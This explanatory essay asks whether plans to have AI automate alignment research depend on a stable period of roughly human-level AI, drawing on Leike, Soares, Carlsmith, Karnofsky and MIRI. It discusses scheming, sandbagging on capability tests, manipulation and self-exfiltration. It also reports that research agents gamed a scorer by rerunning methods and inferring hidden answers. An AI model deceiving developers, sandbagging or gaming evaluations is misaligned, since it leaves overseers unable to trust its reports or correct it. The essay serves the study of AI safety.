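# Do plans to automate alignment research need a stable period of roughly human-level AI?

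## The plan to have AI do alignment research

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check its work. Alignment research is distinct from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able without settling what they will use their abilities for. Much alignment research focuses on superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which does not exist yet. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Since 2022, several of the companies that build the most capable AI have adopted much the same plan, which is to align an AI system of about human ability and then use it to work on aligning its more capable successors.

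The plan starts from a weakness in how companies align chatbots today. In the standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at DeepMind and later led alignment work at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that he did not expect it to scale. It works only while the raters understand what the model has done, and they do not improve when the models do. Someone who can easily judge a short answer may miss a flaw that a model has hidden in a very large codebase. RLHF also teaches a model to avoid the mistakes that people would find, so a model could learn to avoid all of those and still make the ones people would miss.

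Human researchers are also few and slow. Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment had more promising projects than talented people to pursue them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) still found that researchers' time was the bottleneck, because each attempted fix means proposing a method, running the experiment and checking that the result holds up in other settings without making the model less capable. A company can add AI labour by buying more chips, but it can't add experienced alignment researchers that way.

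### The alignment MVP

Leike set out the argument for the plan in March 2022, using the term "alignment MVP" for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. The term comes from the software business, where a minimal viable product, or MVP, is the simplest version of a product that is already useful to somebody.

Leike argued that people today can solve only a small fraction of all problems, and that finding a permanent solution to alignment may be beyond them. He therefore proposed a nearer target that would still lead to a permanent solution if one exists.

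The nearer target looked feasible to him because the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, though it would have to be much more capable than the models of 2022. A system only as good as a human researcher would still work much faster than a person, and its owner could run many copies at once. A laboratory could ask it for a hundred or even a million alignment ideas.

Most of those ideas would probably be poor, so the argument depends heavily on its next premise, that evaluation is often easier than generation. Leike wrote that he finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one. If that holds generally, people can pick the best ideas out of a very large pile, and the laboratory can make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. The systems it aligns with those ideas can then help align more capable successors,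 a process called bootstrapping.

Leike also responded to the doubt that people could pick out the good ideas. He argued that if people cannot recognise a sound proposal even with AI assistance, they will not recognise one from a human colleague either, so the doubt counts equally against doing the research by hand. This argument works better for honest error than for deceit, because human colleagues seldom design bad proposals to get past reviewers. Leike himself told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 episode of the AXRP podcast, that a capable AI might present its results so that acting on them would give the AI more power.

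Leike named one main drawback of building an alignment MVP in 2022. Day-to-day empirical alignment work looks much like other machine learning research, so a system that is good at it may be only a small step from one that speeds up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. Leike thought that AI would take over machine learning research in any case, and that this was limited by how capable the models were. On that view, building an alignment MVP would make little difference to the overall pace of AI progress.

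### From an idea to a company programme

OpenAI adopted the idea within months. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published that August by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, divided the work into training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and training models to do alignment research. OpenAI already had some evidence for the second, because people found on average 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. Using AI to help humans judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone is called scalable oversight.

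The three researchers thought it would be very hard to find a solution that worked at every level of capability, and preferred to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Humans would move step by step from producing research to reviewing it. The researchers thought this system could be "narrower" than a general-purpose AI, with human-level ability only in the relevant domains, and therefore easier to align. Among other limitations, they granted that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unaligned. They also granted that lessons from current models might not carry over if AI development went through major discontinuities, though they expected the transition to be "somewhat continuous".

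In July 2023, OpenAI gave the plan a team, a budget and a target date. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described the goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would run at very large scale to align superintelligence iteratively. Leike would co-lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The announcement listed three things the team had to do to align the automated researcher.

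1. Develop a training method that scales. Here scalable oversight supplies feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, and the team would also study how a model generalises from work that people can supervise to work that they cannot. Leike gave Filan a simple case. One model writes code, another writes a critique of it, and the human only has to confirm that the bug in the critique is real, which is far easier than finding it.
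2. Validate the result. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and, through interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), for signs of trouble in its internals. Leike wanted to keep these checks apart from training, since a model that trains on the test can pass it without being aligned.
3. Stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods catch them. Leike suggested giving such a model a harmless secret aim, for instance getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, so that a success would do no damage.

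OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike told Wiblin that the 20% was a share of everything the company already had or had on order, and that it was set aside for work on the problem, whichever team used it. Since AI companies buy more computing power every year, a fifth of the 2023 total could be a small share of what OpenAI owned by 2027. Leike thought he could get more if he had a good plan for using it.

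"Human-level" is only a rough description, because no AI system has the same profile of strengths as a person. Leike told Filan that he pictured the automated researcher taking over one kind of task after another, rather than replacing particular employees. Some of the tasks are ordinary engineering, such as implementing and running experiments, and he expected the wider field to automate those without his help. His team would work on automating the rest, such as deciding which experiments are worth running or what to do after finishing a paper. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. If people still have to do 1% of the work and AI does its share in almost no time, the same staff can do about 100 times as much research. If people have to do only 0.1%, they can do about 1,000 times as much.

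People would remain involved under this plan, and Leike said that they should always stay in the loop somehow. In this debate, "hand-off" usually means the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in checking or directing alignment research. Bootstrapping can go on for some time before that point, while people still read the work and can reject it.

### The timetable

OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that the figure was a compromise between not knowing how much time there would be and wanting an ambitious deadline that the team could still meet. In a footnote to the 2023 announcement, OpenAI explained that it chose to focus on superintelligence, a harder target than AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches humans across the board), because it was very uncertain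 how fast the technology would develop over the next few years.

Leike explained the schedule to Filan by working backwards from the deadline. By mid-2025, the team should have a good idea of which techniques would align an automated researcher and have mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, the automated researcher should be more or less finished, provided that models were capable enough by then. That left about a year for it to help solve alignment. Leike treated the dates as adjustable. If AI progress slowed, the project would take longer but would be less urgent, and if superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner, the plan would have to change.

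OpenAI's later milestones suggest that the middle date was somewhat early. In September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). Its target for an automated AI researcher, which would set its own research questions, was still March 2028. OpenAI measured the first milestone itself, and both goals concern AI research in general, so they are only a rough guide to how near an automated alignment researcher is.

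### What happened to the plan

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

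OpenAI still pursues parts of the plan. *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, describes alignment as work shared by many teams alongside its dedicated ones, and in 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher to improve oversight of increasingly capable models. This work is now part of a larger programme of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote about the danger of this in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, paraphrases him as saying that developers have so far mostly steered progress toward recursive self-improvement, and toward automated alignment researchers along with it.

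Google DeepMind has worked on the same components. Leike mentioned its related research to Filan in 2023, and in 2025 the company published an approach to AGI safety that relies on AI-assisted human judgement, which it calls amplified oversight.

Anthropic has the most explicit surviving version of the plan. In January 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, saying he was more optimistic than he had ever been. He argued that researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align superintelligence directly. He considered this problem manageable because people can still read and understand what a researcher of about their own ability is doing. He reasoned that if humans could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

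He also thought that such a researcher was in sight. By his account, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts, and since a model released in early 2025 it had been good enough to pass the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. Anthropic's newer models also scored as much better aligned than those of the previous spring in automated audits, where one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour from another and a third judges the result. Leike called this measure very imperfect. But he said his team had made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success and include alignment research.

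Evidence from August fits both halves of that assessment. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as the way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In the underlying study, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose training methods and test them against ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the team chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure them. The agents therefore always had a score to improve, and nobody had to judge whether a new idea was good.

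### The time the plan needs

In each version of the plan, developers must first build an AI that can do alignment research, then satisfy themselves that they can trust it, and then let it work. The results have to be ready before anyone builds the system they are meant to align. Leike's 2023 timetable allowed roughly a year for the automated researcher's work. In his January 2026 post, he warned that, with the automation of AI research under way, there might not be much time to work out how to align superintelligence.

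The time available depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People in the field call a takeoff fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years. By late 2026 developers were at least discussing deliberate limits on the pace. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A day later, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the start of the model's training from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new model to improve future ones.

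Critics of the plan think that intervals of this size miss the scale of the problem. They argue that an automated researcher is useful because it is about as able as the people who check it, and that AI may pass through that level too quickly for the research to get done. Leike, however, called a fast takeoff reasonably likely in 2023 and saw automated researchers as the best chance of keeping up with one. So does the plan assume that AI will stay near the human level for a while, and if so, how long would it have to stay there?

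## What a stable period of roughly human-level AI could mean

"Human-level" has to be defined first, because no AI has the same strengths as a person. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit, predicts that weak AI will combine subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong AI will fall well outside the human range. If a human-level period required an AI that resembled a person, it might never happen.

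It is more useful to define the human-level period by what AI can do for alignment research, as the time when the best AI can do most of that research but is not yet far beyond human experts. This fits Leike's expectation that AI will take over the work one kind of task at a time. By this definition, the period had probably not begun by late 2026. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested had beaten people only on problems with a clear score, and much alignment research has no such score.

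Two systems that are equally good at alignment research could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Leike told Filan that he cared about whether a model could lie coherently, persuade an engineer to release it, or copy its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) out of the company's control. He wanted to measure those skills separately and compare them with the model's usefulness as a researcher. Wide factual knowledge did not particularly scare him.

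### Five senses of "stable period"

"Stable" could mean at least five things here, and the world could have some of them without the others.

1. Plateau. The capabilities of the best AI stop rising within the human-level range, although developers keep trying to raise them. For example, a company trains a model that is as good at alignment research as its staff, spends ten times as much on the next one, and gets almost no improvement.
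2. Deliberate stop. Developers could build a more capable AI but choose not to until alignment research has reached some result. For example, a company has the chips and the data for its next training run and waits two years while its automated researchers work.
3. Long passage. The human-level period lasts for years, whether or not capabilities keep rising during it. For example, AI gets a little better at research every month for five years, and nobody ever pauses.
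4. Enough research per step. Before anyone builds a more capable generation of AI, people and existing AI finish the alignment research that the new generation requires. This compares work done with work needed, so the calendar time can be very short. If the next model takes 500 researcher-years to align and the automated researchers do 1,000 researcher-years of work a week, they need half a week.
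5. Small steps. Each generation is only slightly more capable than the one that helped to align it. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a critique from December 2022, illustrates this with IQ scores. A system with an IQ of 100 might find alignment techniques that work on a system with an IQ of 102, but the same techniques might fail on one with an IQ of 200.

If a plateau or a deliberate stop lasts, AI spends a long time at roughly human level, but that can also happen without either. Whether AI improves in small steps does not depend on calendar time. A company could train thirty slightly better models in three months, or wait ten years and then train one that is enormously better.

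The other four would help to bring about enough research per step. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, is a very brief deliberate stop, and it is long enough only if automated researchers can do the necessary alignment research in two weeks. That depends on how much of the work can run in parallel and how much has to wait for experiments, so the half-week in the example above is a best case.

Leike did not assume that AI would stay at roughly human level for long. When Filan asked how fast a takeoff he had in mind, he said he did not know, but compared it with AI systems for Go and for video games such as StarCraft, which had improved a great deal from one week to the next. To keep up with that speed, he was counting on automated researchers who could do thousands of years of equivalent work every week, so that enough research would get done at each step of improvement.

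### Three versions of the plan

Whether automating alignment research needs a stable period also depends on the plan. Taken literally, the shortest summary that Leike gave Filan describes a single hand-off at a fixed level of capability, in which developers build one automated researcher, satisfy themselves that it is trustworthy, give it the whole problem and wait for the answer.

Later in the same interview, Leike gave a different account. He did not think a human-level researcher would start on superintelligence right away, because the problem is so unlike today's alignment work. A superintelligence would act in every domain, and its developers would want much more confidence than a set of tests can give, perhaps including mathematical guarantees. He expected step-by-step bootstrapping, in which the automated researcher would first work on aligning the next version of itself, which would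 be more capable and could take on more of the problem.

In the third version, which Leike also described, AI is only an assistant and humans judge its output. Researchers could give a model small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a paper they had just written and suggesting the next experiments. They could rate each suggestion immediately, without waiting to see whether the project succeeded, and combine many such tasks into a larger piece of work. A model that works this way would not need long-term goals of its own. Leike accepted that it might be less capable than a model trained on whole projects, but said this mattered less for a research tool than for a commercial chatbot, because the tool does not have to compete in a market.

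Real programmes can mix these versions. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, described a common combination in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). AI could do all the research at the level of the best human experts while people evaluated the results as they arrived and intervened only when they found a problem. Research can therefore be fully automated without a hand-off.

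The table shows which kinds of stability each version needs.

| Sense of "stable" | One hand-off at a fixed level | Step-by-step bootstrapping | AI as an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Needed, unless developers stop | Not needed | Not needed |
| Deliberate stop | Needed, unless there is a plateau | Only if research falls behind | Only if the passage is short |
| Long passage | Not enough by itself | Not needed | Needed |
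| Enough research per step | Needed for the whole jump to superintelligence | Needed at every step | Needed, at the pace of human review |
| Small steps | Not needed | Needed | Little help |

If developers hand off alignment research only once, an AI of fixed ability has to finish the entire job. If they build more capable models in the meantime, they will not yet know how to align them. A long passage through the human-level range does not prevent this, because capabilities keep rising throughout. Capabilities therefore have to stay fixed, either because progress stalls or because developers hold it back, unless the AI finishes before the next model is ready. Leike noted that large training runs usually take a few months, so the AI would have roughly that long. Small steps do not matter in this version because it goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in one jump.

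Bootstrapping can work while capabilities keep improving. Ten rounds of improvement could fit into a few months if automated researchers completed the necessary alignment work in each one. More time at roughly human level would make that easier, but the plan could succeed without it. The steps do have to be small, because the techniques that one generation develops must work on the next. Leike relied on this in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that aligning the next generation of a model is substantially easier than aligning a superintelligence. Developers would need to pause deliberately only when the research for the next step was running late, but they would have to be willing to do so.

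Plans that use AI as an assistant need the most calendar time. People read, argue and change their minds at human speed, however quickly the model works, so the human-level period has to last long enough for them to judge the important results. If it would otherwise be too short, developers have to lengthen it by stopping the development of more capable models. Increasing capability in small steps helps little, because people do not become better judges with each new model. They can use AI to help them judge, but the more they depend on it, the more the plan becomes bootstrapping.

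The only thing all three versions need is enough research at each step. None of them needs a plateau, which is the most literal meaning of "a stable period of roughly human-level AI". The case for needing capabilities to stay still is strongest for the single hand-off, which is also the version furthest from what Leike described in detail.

### How critics have put the objection

Critics raised the problem before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, and their earliest argument was about sudden changes in what AI can do. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicted that AI systems would at some point start to work very well in domains far outside their training, but that their alignment would not extend to those domains. He called this a "sharp left turn".

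He starts by arguing that many different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies all of them. Training therefore tends to produce and preserve general ability. Nothing comparable pushes an AI toward the particular goals its developers have in mind.

Soares supported this with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires and invented contraception rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

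He then imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in simulations and video games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters shut it down, and to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft. Its developers conclude that alignment is easy. Then its abilities leap ahead. Its training to reason more accurately carries over, but its training to accept being shut down does not.

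If Soares is right, the plan has a problem that more time may not fix. Tests on an automated researcher would be weak evidence about its successor if a sharp left turn came between them. Slowing AI research done by AI would not rule out such a turn either. Soares said in a footnote that recursive self-improvement is only one way it could happen, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

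The argument depends heavily on one historical case, and Soares acknowledged some of its limits. He accepted that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee difficulties and adjust their training, though he did not think existing proposals made good use of that advantage. He also thought alignment was a normal scientific problem that almost nobody was trying to solve, not an extraordinarily hard one. In a follow-up post, he reviewed current research proposals to explain why he considered this part of the problem neglected. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, though the review is mostly pessimistic overall.

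The same review traces the idea to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022. Yudkowsky is also known for the claim that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal. He defended it in the discussion under MIRI's 2025 essay by comparing AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whatever the citizens learn while the dragon is young and weak has to hold the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. He argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, or whether the change is divided into smaller pieces. On this view, a longer or more gradual transition would not make the plan safe.

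Others in the discussion disagreed. One replied that conditions before and after a critical point can be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. If AI systems began plotting against people well before they could succeed, researchers could study the plotting and test remedies while mistakes were still survivable. Another thought that a three-year window with human-level AI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. So the two sides disagree about whether a stable period is worth having, as well as whether there will be one.

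The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the human-level target in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023). He welcomed the announcement, especially its budget and the admission that current techniques would not scale, but was deeply sceptical of the plan. He argued that an automated alignment researcher is also an automated capabilities researcher, and very probably an AGI. Developers would therefore have to align an AGI before they had any help, and hit what he called an "at best rather narrow window" between systems too weak to be useful and systems they could not align, and they might not notice if they overshot it. He also doubted that a human level existed at all, because AI and people have such different strengths.

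Mowshowitz also argued that alignment could be lost after the first system. He compared a chain of AIs that align one another to a game of telephone, in which errors build up as players pass a message along. At every step a less capable system has to align a more capable one, and he saw no reason to expect the process to recover lost alignment. He also expected automated checks to become superhuman at finding problems that resembled past ones but to stay worse than people at finding new kinds.

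He did grant that small steps help and make it easier to experiment. He also found it plausible that easier problems are holding up work on the hard ones, in which case quick automated work on the easier ones could be valuable. If he pursued such a plan himself, he would first try to get a less capable system to align a more capable one.

In its essay, MIRI argues against a plateau. It sees no ceiling at the human level because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons, developers can change software much more easily than evolution can change a brain, and adding computing power sometimes only requires connecting more chips. It gives the example of Go, where AI went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Critics in the comments called this an unusually favourable example and pointed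 to fields where progress had taken years or decades.

Even if MIRI is right that AI will not get stuck at the human level, that does not rule out a version of the plan that doesn't require it to. But the essay also makes the broader claim that plans to align superintelligence with unaligned AI are unsound, and suggests that alignment could take several generations of researchers. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence.

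### The objection in five premises

These critics make related arguments but do not all rely on the same claim. Their combined case has five premises.

1. Order. No level of capability is both useful and safe. By the time an AI can do most alignment research, it is already too dangerous to use without the solution that it was supposed to find.
2. Speed. If nobody intervenes, AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time, perhaps months or less.
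3. Workload. The alignment research that has to happen in that time would take longer, even with automated researchers doing most of it.
4. Succession. Alignment does not carry over to the next generation. Techniques that work on one generation fail on a more capable one, and developers do not discover this in time to repair them.
5. No slowdown. Developers will not pause or slow down for long enough to let the research finish.

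Three of the premises, speed, workload and no slowdown, form one argument that the human-level period will be too short, and critics have to establish all three. If the period lasts many years, there may be time for a large amount of research. If little work remains, it may fit into a few weeks. If much work remains and AI is advancing quickly, developers can still create time by stopping.

Either order or succession alone would make the plan fail. If order is true, developers never get an automated researcher that they can safely use, however long they have. If succession is true, they may get a trustworthy researcher and do an enormous amount of work with it, but the results will fail on the system that matters. Speed, workload and no slowdown make the plan fail only if all three are true.

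A critic who gave speed, workload and no slowdown a 70% chance each, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three hold at about 34%. But they are not independent. Very fast progress leaves companies and governments less time to agree on a slowdown, which makes a slowdown less likely. The AI labour that produces fast progress can also do alignment research, however, so workload may be less likely to hold when speed does. Leike told Filan that alignment could gain more than capabilities from the same automation because its research community is much smaller.

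*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a 2022 critique, gives some reason to expect that AI developers would not slow down. It describes how a company might talk itself out of stopping. In its example, the company's current model doubles the speed of alignment research, a slightly larger one promises to make that research ten times faster, and every model so far has been safe, so even a researcher who cares about alignment has a reason to build the next one. A rival may also be only a few months behind. The critique predicts that developers would mostly use AI assistants for capabilities research unless companies made major changes, and it reports finding nothing in OpenAI's plan about how the company would decide when to scale up.

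Carlsmith warns that developers could still fail for lack of time after building an alignment MVP, by which he means an AI that safely does all alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He considers it extremely dangerous to rush through automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI. He still favours automation because human researchers are slow and scarce, so relying on them would require developers to hold back for much longer. He sees a deliberate stop and an automated researcher as complements, since a better researcher shortens the stop needed.

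The most pessimistic critics rely mainly on arguments other than a lack of time. Soares's sharp left turn and Mowshowitz's game of telephone are both arguments for succession, and Mowshowitz's doubts about the first automated researcher are closer to order. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2025 discussion that Anthropic would fail even with two extra years to test its ideas on AI that was not yet dangerous. Several guaranteed years of stability would answer the argument from speed, workload and no slowdown, but they would satisfy these critics only if researchers could also use the time to find out whether order and succession are true.

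## Whether AI can help with alignment before it is dangerous

The order premise is that no level of capability is both useful and safe. Testing this premise means comparing two thresholds. An AI reaches the usefulness threshold when it can do most alignment research about as well as good human researchers. It reaches the danger threshold when it could deceive its developers, escape their control or take power from people if it tried. The plan to automate alignment research needs AI to reach the usefulness threshold first, so that developers can use an automated researcher while they could still recover from its mistakes or disloyalty.

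The danger threshold depends on what an AI could do if it tried, regardless of what it wants, so a system past the threshold might still be perfectly trustworthy. If AI reaches the threshold before it can help with alignment, developers therefore still have options, but they must align or contain the system before it has done any of the research that was meant to show them how.

Because AI has uneven strengths, it may acquire the skills behind each threshold at different times. For example, it might be excellent at finding security flaws but bad at keeping up a lie.

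### Filan's challenge to Leike

Daniel Filan put a version of the order premise to Jan Leike in their 2023 interview. He said that an automated alignment researcher has to be creative enough to have ideas that people have not had, plan toward a goal, take non-obvious steps on the way and learn about the world as it goes. It also has to be very good at thinking about misalignment, and someone might reasonably consider that combination dangerous in itself. Filan also asked what problems such a researcher would have left to solve, since its developers would already have aligned a very capable AI to get it.

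Leike answered the last question by saying that the researcher would still have to work out how to align a superintelligence, which he considered a very different problem. He said that whether useful or dangerous skills appear first is ultimately an empirical question. The order is hard to predict as developers scale models up, though he hoped that research on predicting new abilities would help. This uncertainty was a reason to measure a model's dangerous skills separately from its usefulness, as he proposed.

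He did not think creativity was a warning sign. In his view, language models and image generators were already more creative on average than people, because they draw on everything in their training data, while an individual has seen only a little of it. Those models were not dangerous, so creativity alone can't make an AI dangerous.

Leike also thought an automated researcher would not need long-run goals if it did only small, well-defined tasks. OpenAI had recently tried something similar in mathematics, where training a model on feedback about every step of its reasoning worked better than rewarding it only for reaching the right answer. Leike did not know whether the same approach could match training on the results of whole projects.

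Filan replied that this was hard to reconcile with the aim of automating 99.9% of alignment research. He argued that working out what is needed to get an aligned AI is a large part of the difficulty, and that even a small task, such as looking at some results and deciding what to do next, requires a view of the larger purpose. Leike agreed that the model would need that context, but said developers could describe the broader goal in its instructions. He added that because people would rate each suggestion immediately, training would never reward the model for what happened four years later.

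Leike is right that a model can know about a long-term goal without having learned to pursue it, and this answers part of the worry. But a long chain of small tasks still works toward a long-term goal, and keeping each task short gives less protection when fewer people are involved between the steps. If AI did 99.9% of the work, it would also make most of the decisions about the direction of the research, and that is the kind of system Filan was asking about.

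### Whether research requires dangerous habits

In late 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares had a more detailed argument over Slack about why the two thresholds might be hard to separate. Karnofsky summarized it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed in full.

They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it meets three conditions:

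- It is powerful enough to disempower humanity.
- It aims at what they call convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources, keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any goal.
- It does not reliably avoid actions that its developers would obviously consider unacceptable, such as making and using a bioweapon.

They also agreed on one way that developers could produce such an AI. Developers could reward it for ambitious results that people could not achieve themselves, which would push it toward those subgoals, while teaching it to avoid only the bad actions they would catch.

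Karnofsky therefore proposed a training method that he considered much safer, though unrealistic. He imagined a language model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and assumed that learning to predict text had given it the raw ability to replace a top alignment researcher. Its developers would then use a tiny amount of further training, perhaps ten rounds, to make it act exactly like one particular researcher, whom the summary calls Alice. Alice has some ambition but would never do anything appalling, so both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of her would be safe.

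Soares still expected the result to be dangerous, partly because of what research requires. When Alice reaches a point that nobody has reached before, she has no plan or precedent to follow. She gets past it by asking what she is really trying to achieve, building general understanding and removing obstacles. An AI that predicts her correctly at such moments has to learn the same habits, and these lead toward the dangerous subgoals. Reflecting on one's goals can also change them. An AI without these habits would work aimlessly, and might finish analysing every neuron in a network and then start again with the first.

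He also thought that restraint is much harder to learn than these habits. Human writing is full of people making plans and overcoming obstacles, and those lessons carry over to new situations. It has less evidence of whether somebody is truly decent. If Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still would not murder strangers for their money, because that is a bad way to get paperclips, so a model could predict her behaviour well without learning whether she is kind. As in his argument for a sharp left turn, an AI would notice and correct its bad planning, but not a flaw in its restraint.

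Soares was about 85% confident in this argument. He said his confidence came from imagining a game in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and an opponent names the training data that would have prevented it. Karnofsky thought someone who had examined the question in much more detail might reasonably reach about 70%, but he did not trust that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed. He suspected a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid egregious acts. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many ways and not very reflective.

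A later reviewer of the exchange thought neither side had a decisive case, but noted that Karnofsky's hopes rested on an AI that imitates people imperfectly. The imitation would have to be good enough to be useful, but not so good that the AI had the ambitions of a person with great power. The reviewer was not sure that any imitation could meet both conditions.

The two men also discussed what evidence might change their minds. Karnofsky suggested that Soares should worry less if an AI trained with roughly the methods of the time became the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper while still seeming silly in important ways. Karnofsky himself would worry more if AI were often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing of that kind in alignment. Soares doubted that the signal would be clear, because he thinks much of the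 alignment work that others admire is hopeless.

### Useful but untrustworthy AI

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He adds that such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself at some point. So for at least some period before a loss of control, somebody would probably have an AI capable of serving as an alignment MVP.

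The argument that AI can help with alignment before it is dangerous works best if "dangerous" means able to take over the world, since that would probably take a wide range of abilities, including research. An AI might need far fewer abilities to break into computers and do serious damage. Even if Carlsmith is right, the level of ability at which AI can help with alignment might be very close to the level at which it becomes dangerous. Developers would then still have to get honest work out of a capable researcher.

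He worries that such an AI might be scheming, which means deceiving its developers to gain or keep power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back good work, which is called sandbagging. It could also manipulate people or copy itself out of the company's control. And it might do badly at alignment research while doing well in other sciences, so success in those sciences would no longer be good evidence that developers could automate alignment research.

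Carlsmith gives three ways in which the plan could still work.

1. Scheming does not arise by default in the AIs that developers want to use.
2. Scheming does arise by default, but developers detect or prevent it.
3. Developers get safe research at the level of top human experts out of an AI that is scheming. Carlsmith finds this option quite scary. It would probably require strong methods for evaluating the research itself, and much alignment research is hard to judge.

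Sandbagging also weakens Leike's proposal to measure both abilities, because a scheming model that could escape might deliberately fail the test. Such measurements are most reliable for models that are not scheming, and developers have the least reason to fear those models.

### How useful AI had become by late 2026

AI has had its best results in alignment research on problems that have a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem that resembles humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. They scored each method by how far it raised the strong model above the weak one, where 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days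 tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented the work in April as a test of whether alignment research could keep up with AI progress.

The agents could submit methods for scoring as often as they liked. They exploited this by running the same method many times and keeping the luckiest result, and by working out some of the hidden answers from changes in their score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The tricks probably inflated the 0.97 score, although the method behind it also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not practised on. When the researchers tried another of the best methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

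Chen and colleagues took more precautions in the August study in which agents beat experienced researchers. Five agents worked on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours, trying one training method after another on a small model. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any of them did not improve. A monitor read the agents' code before each run, and Chen's team kept one more benchmark hidden until the end.

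The agents' methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers' methods closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because each researcher submitted an idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

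Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The work took about 60 hours, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

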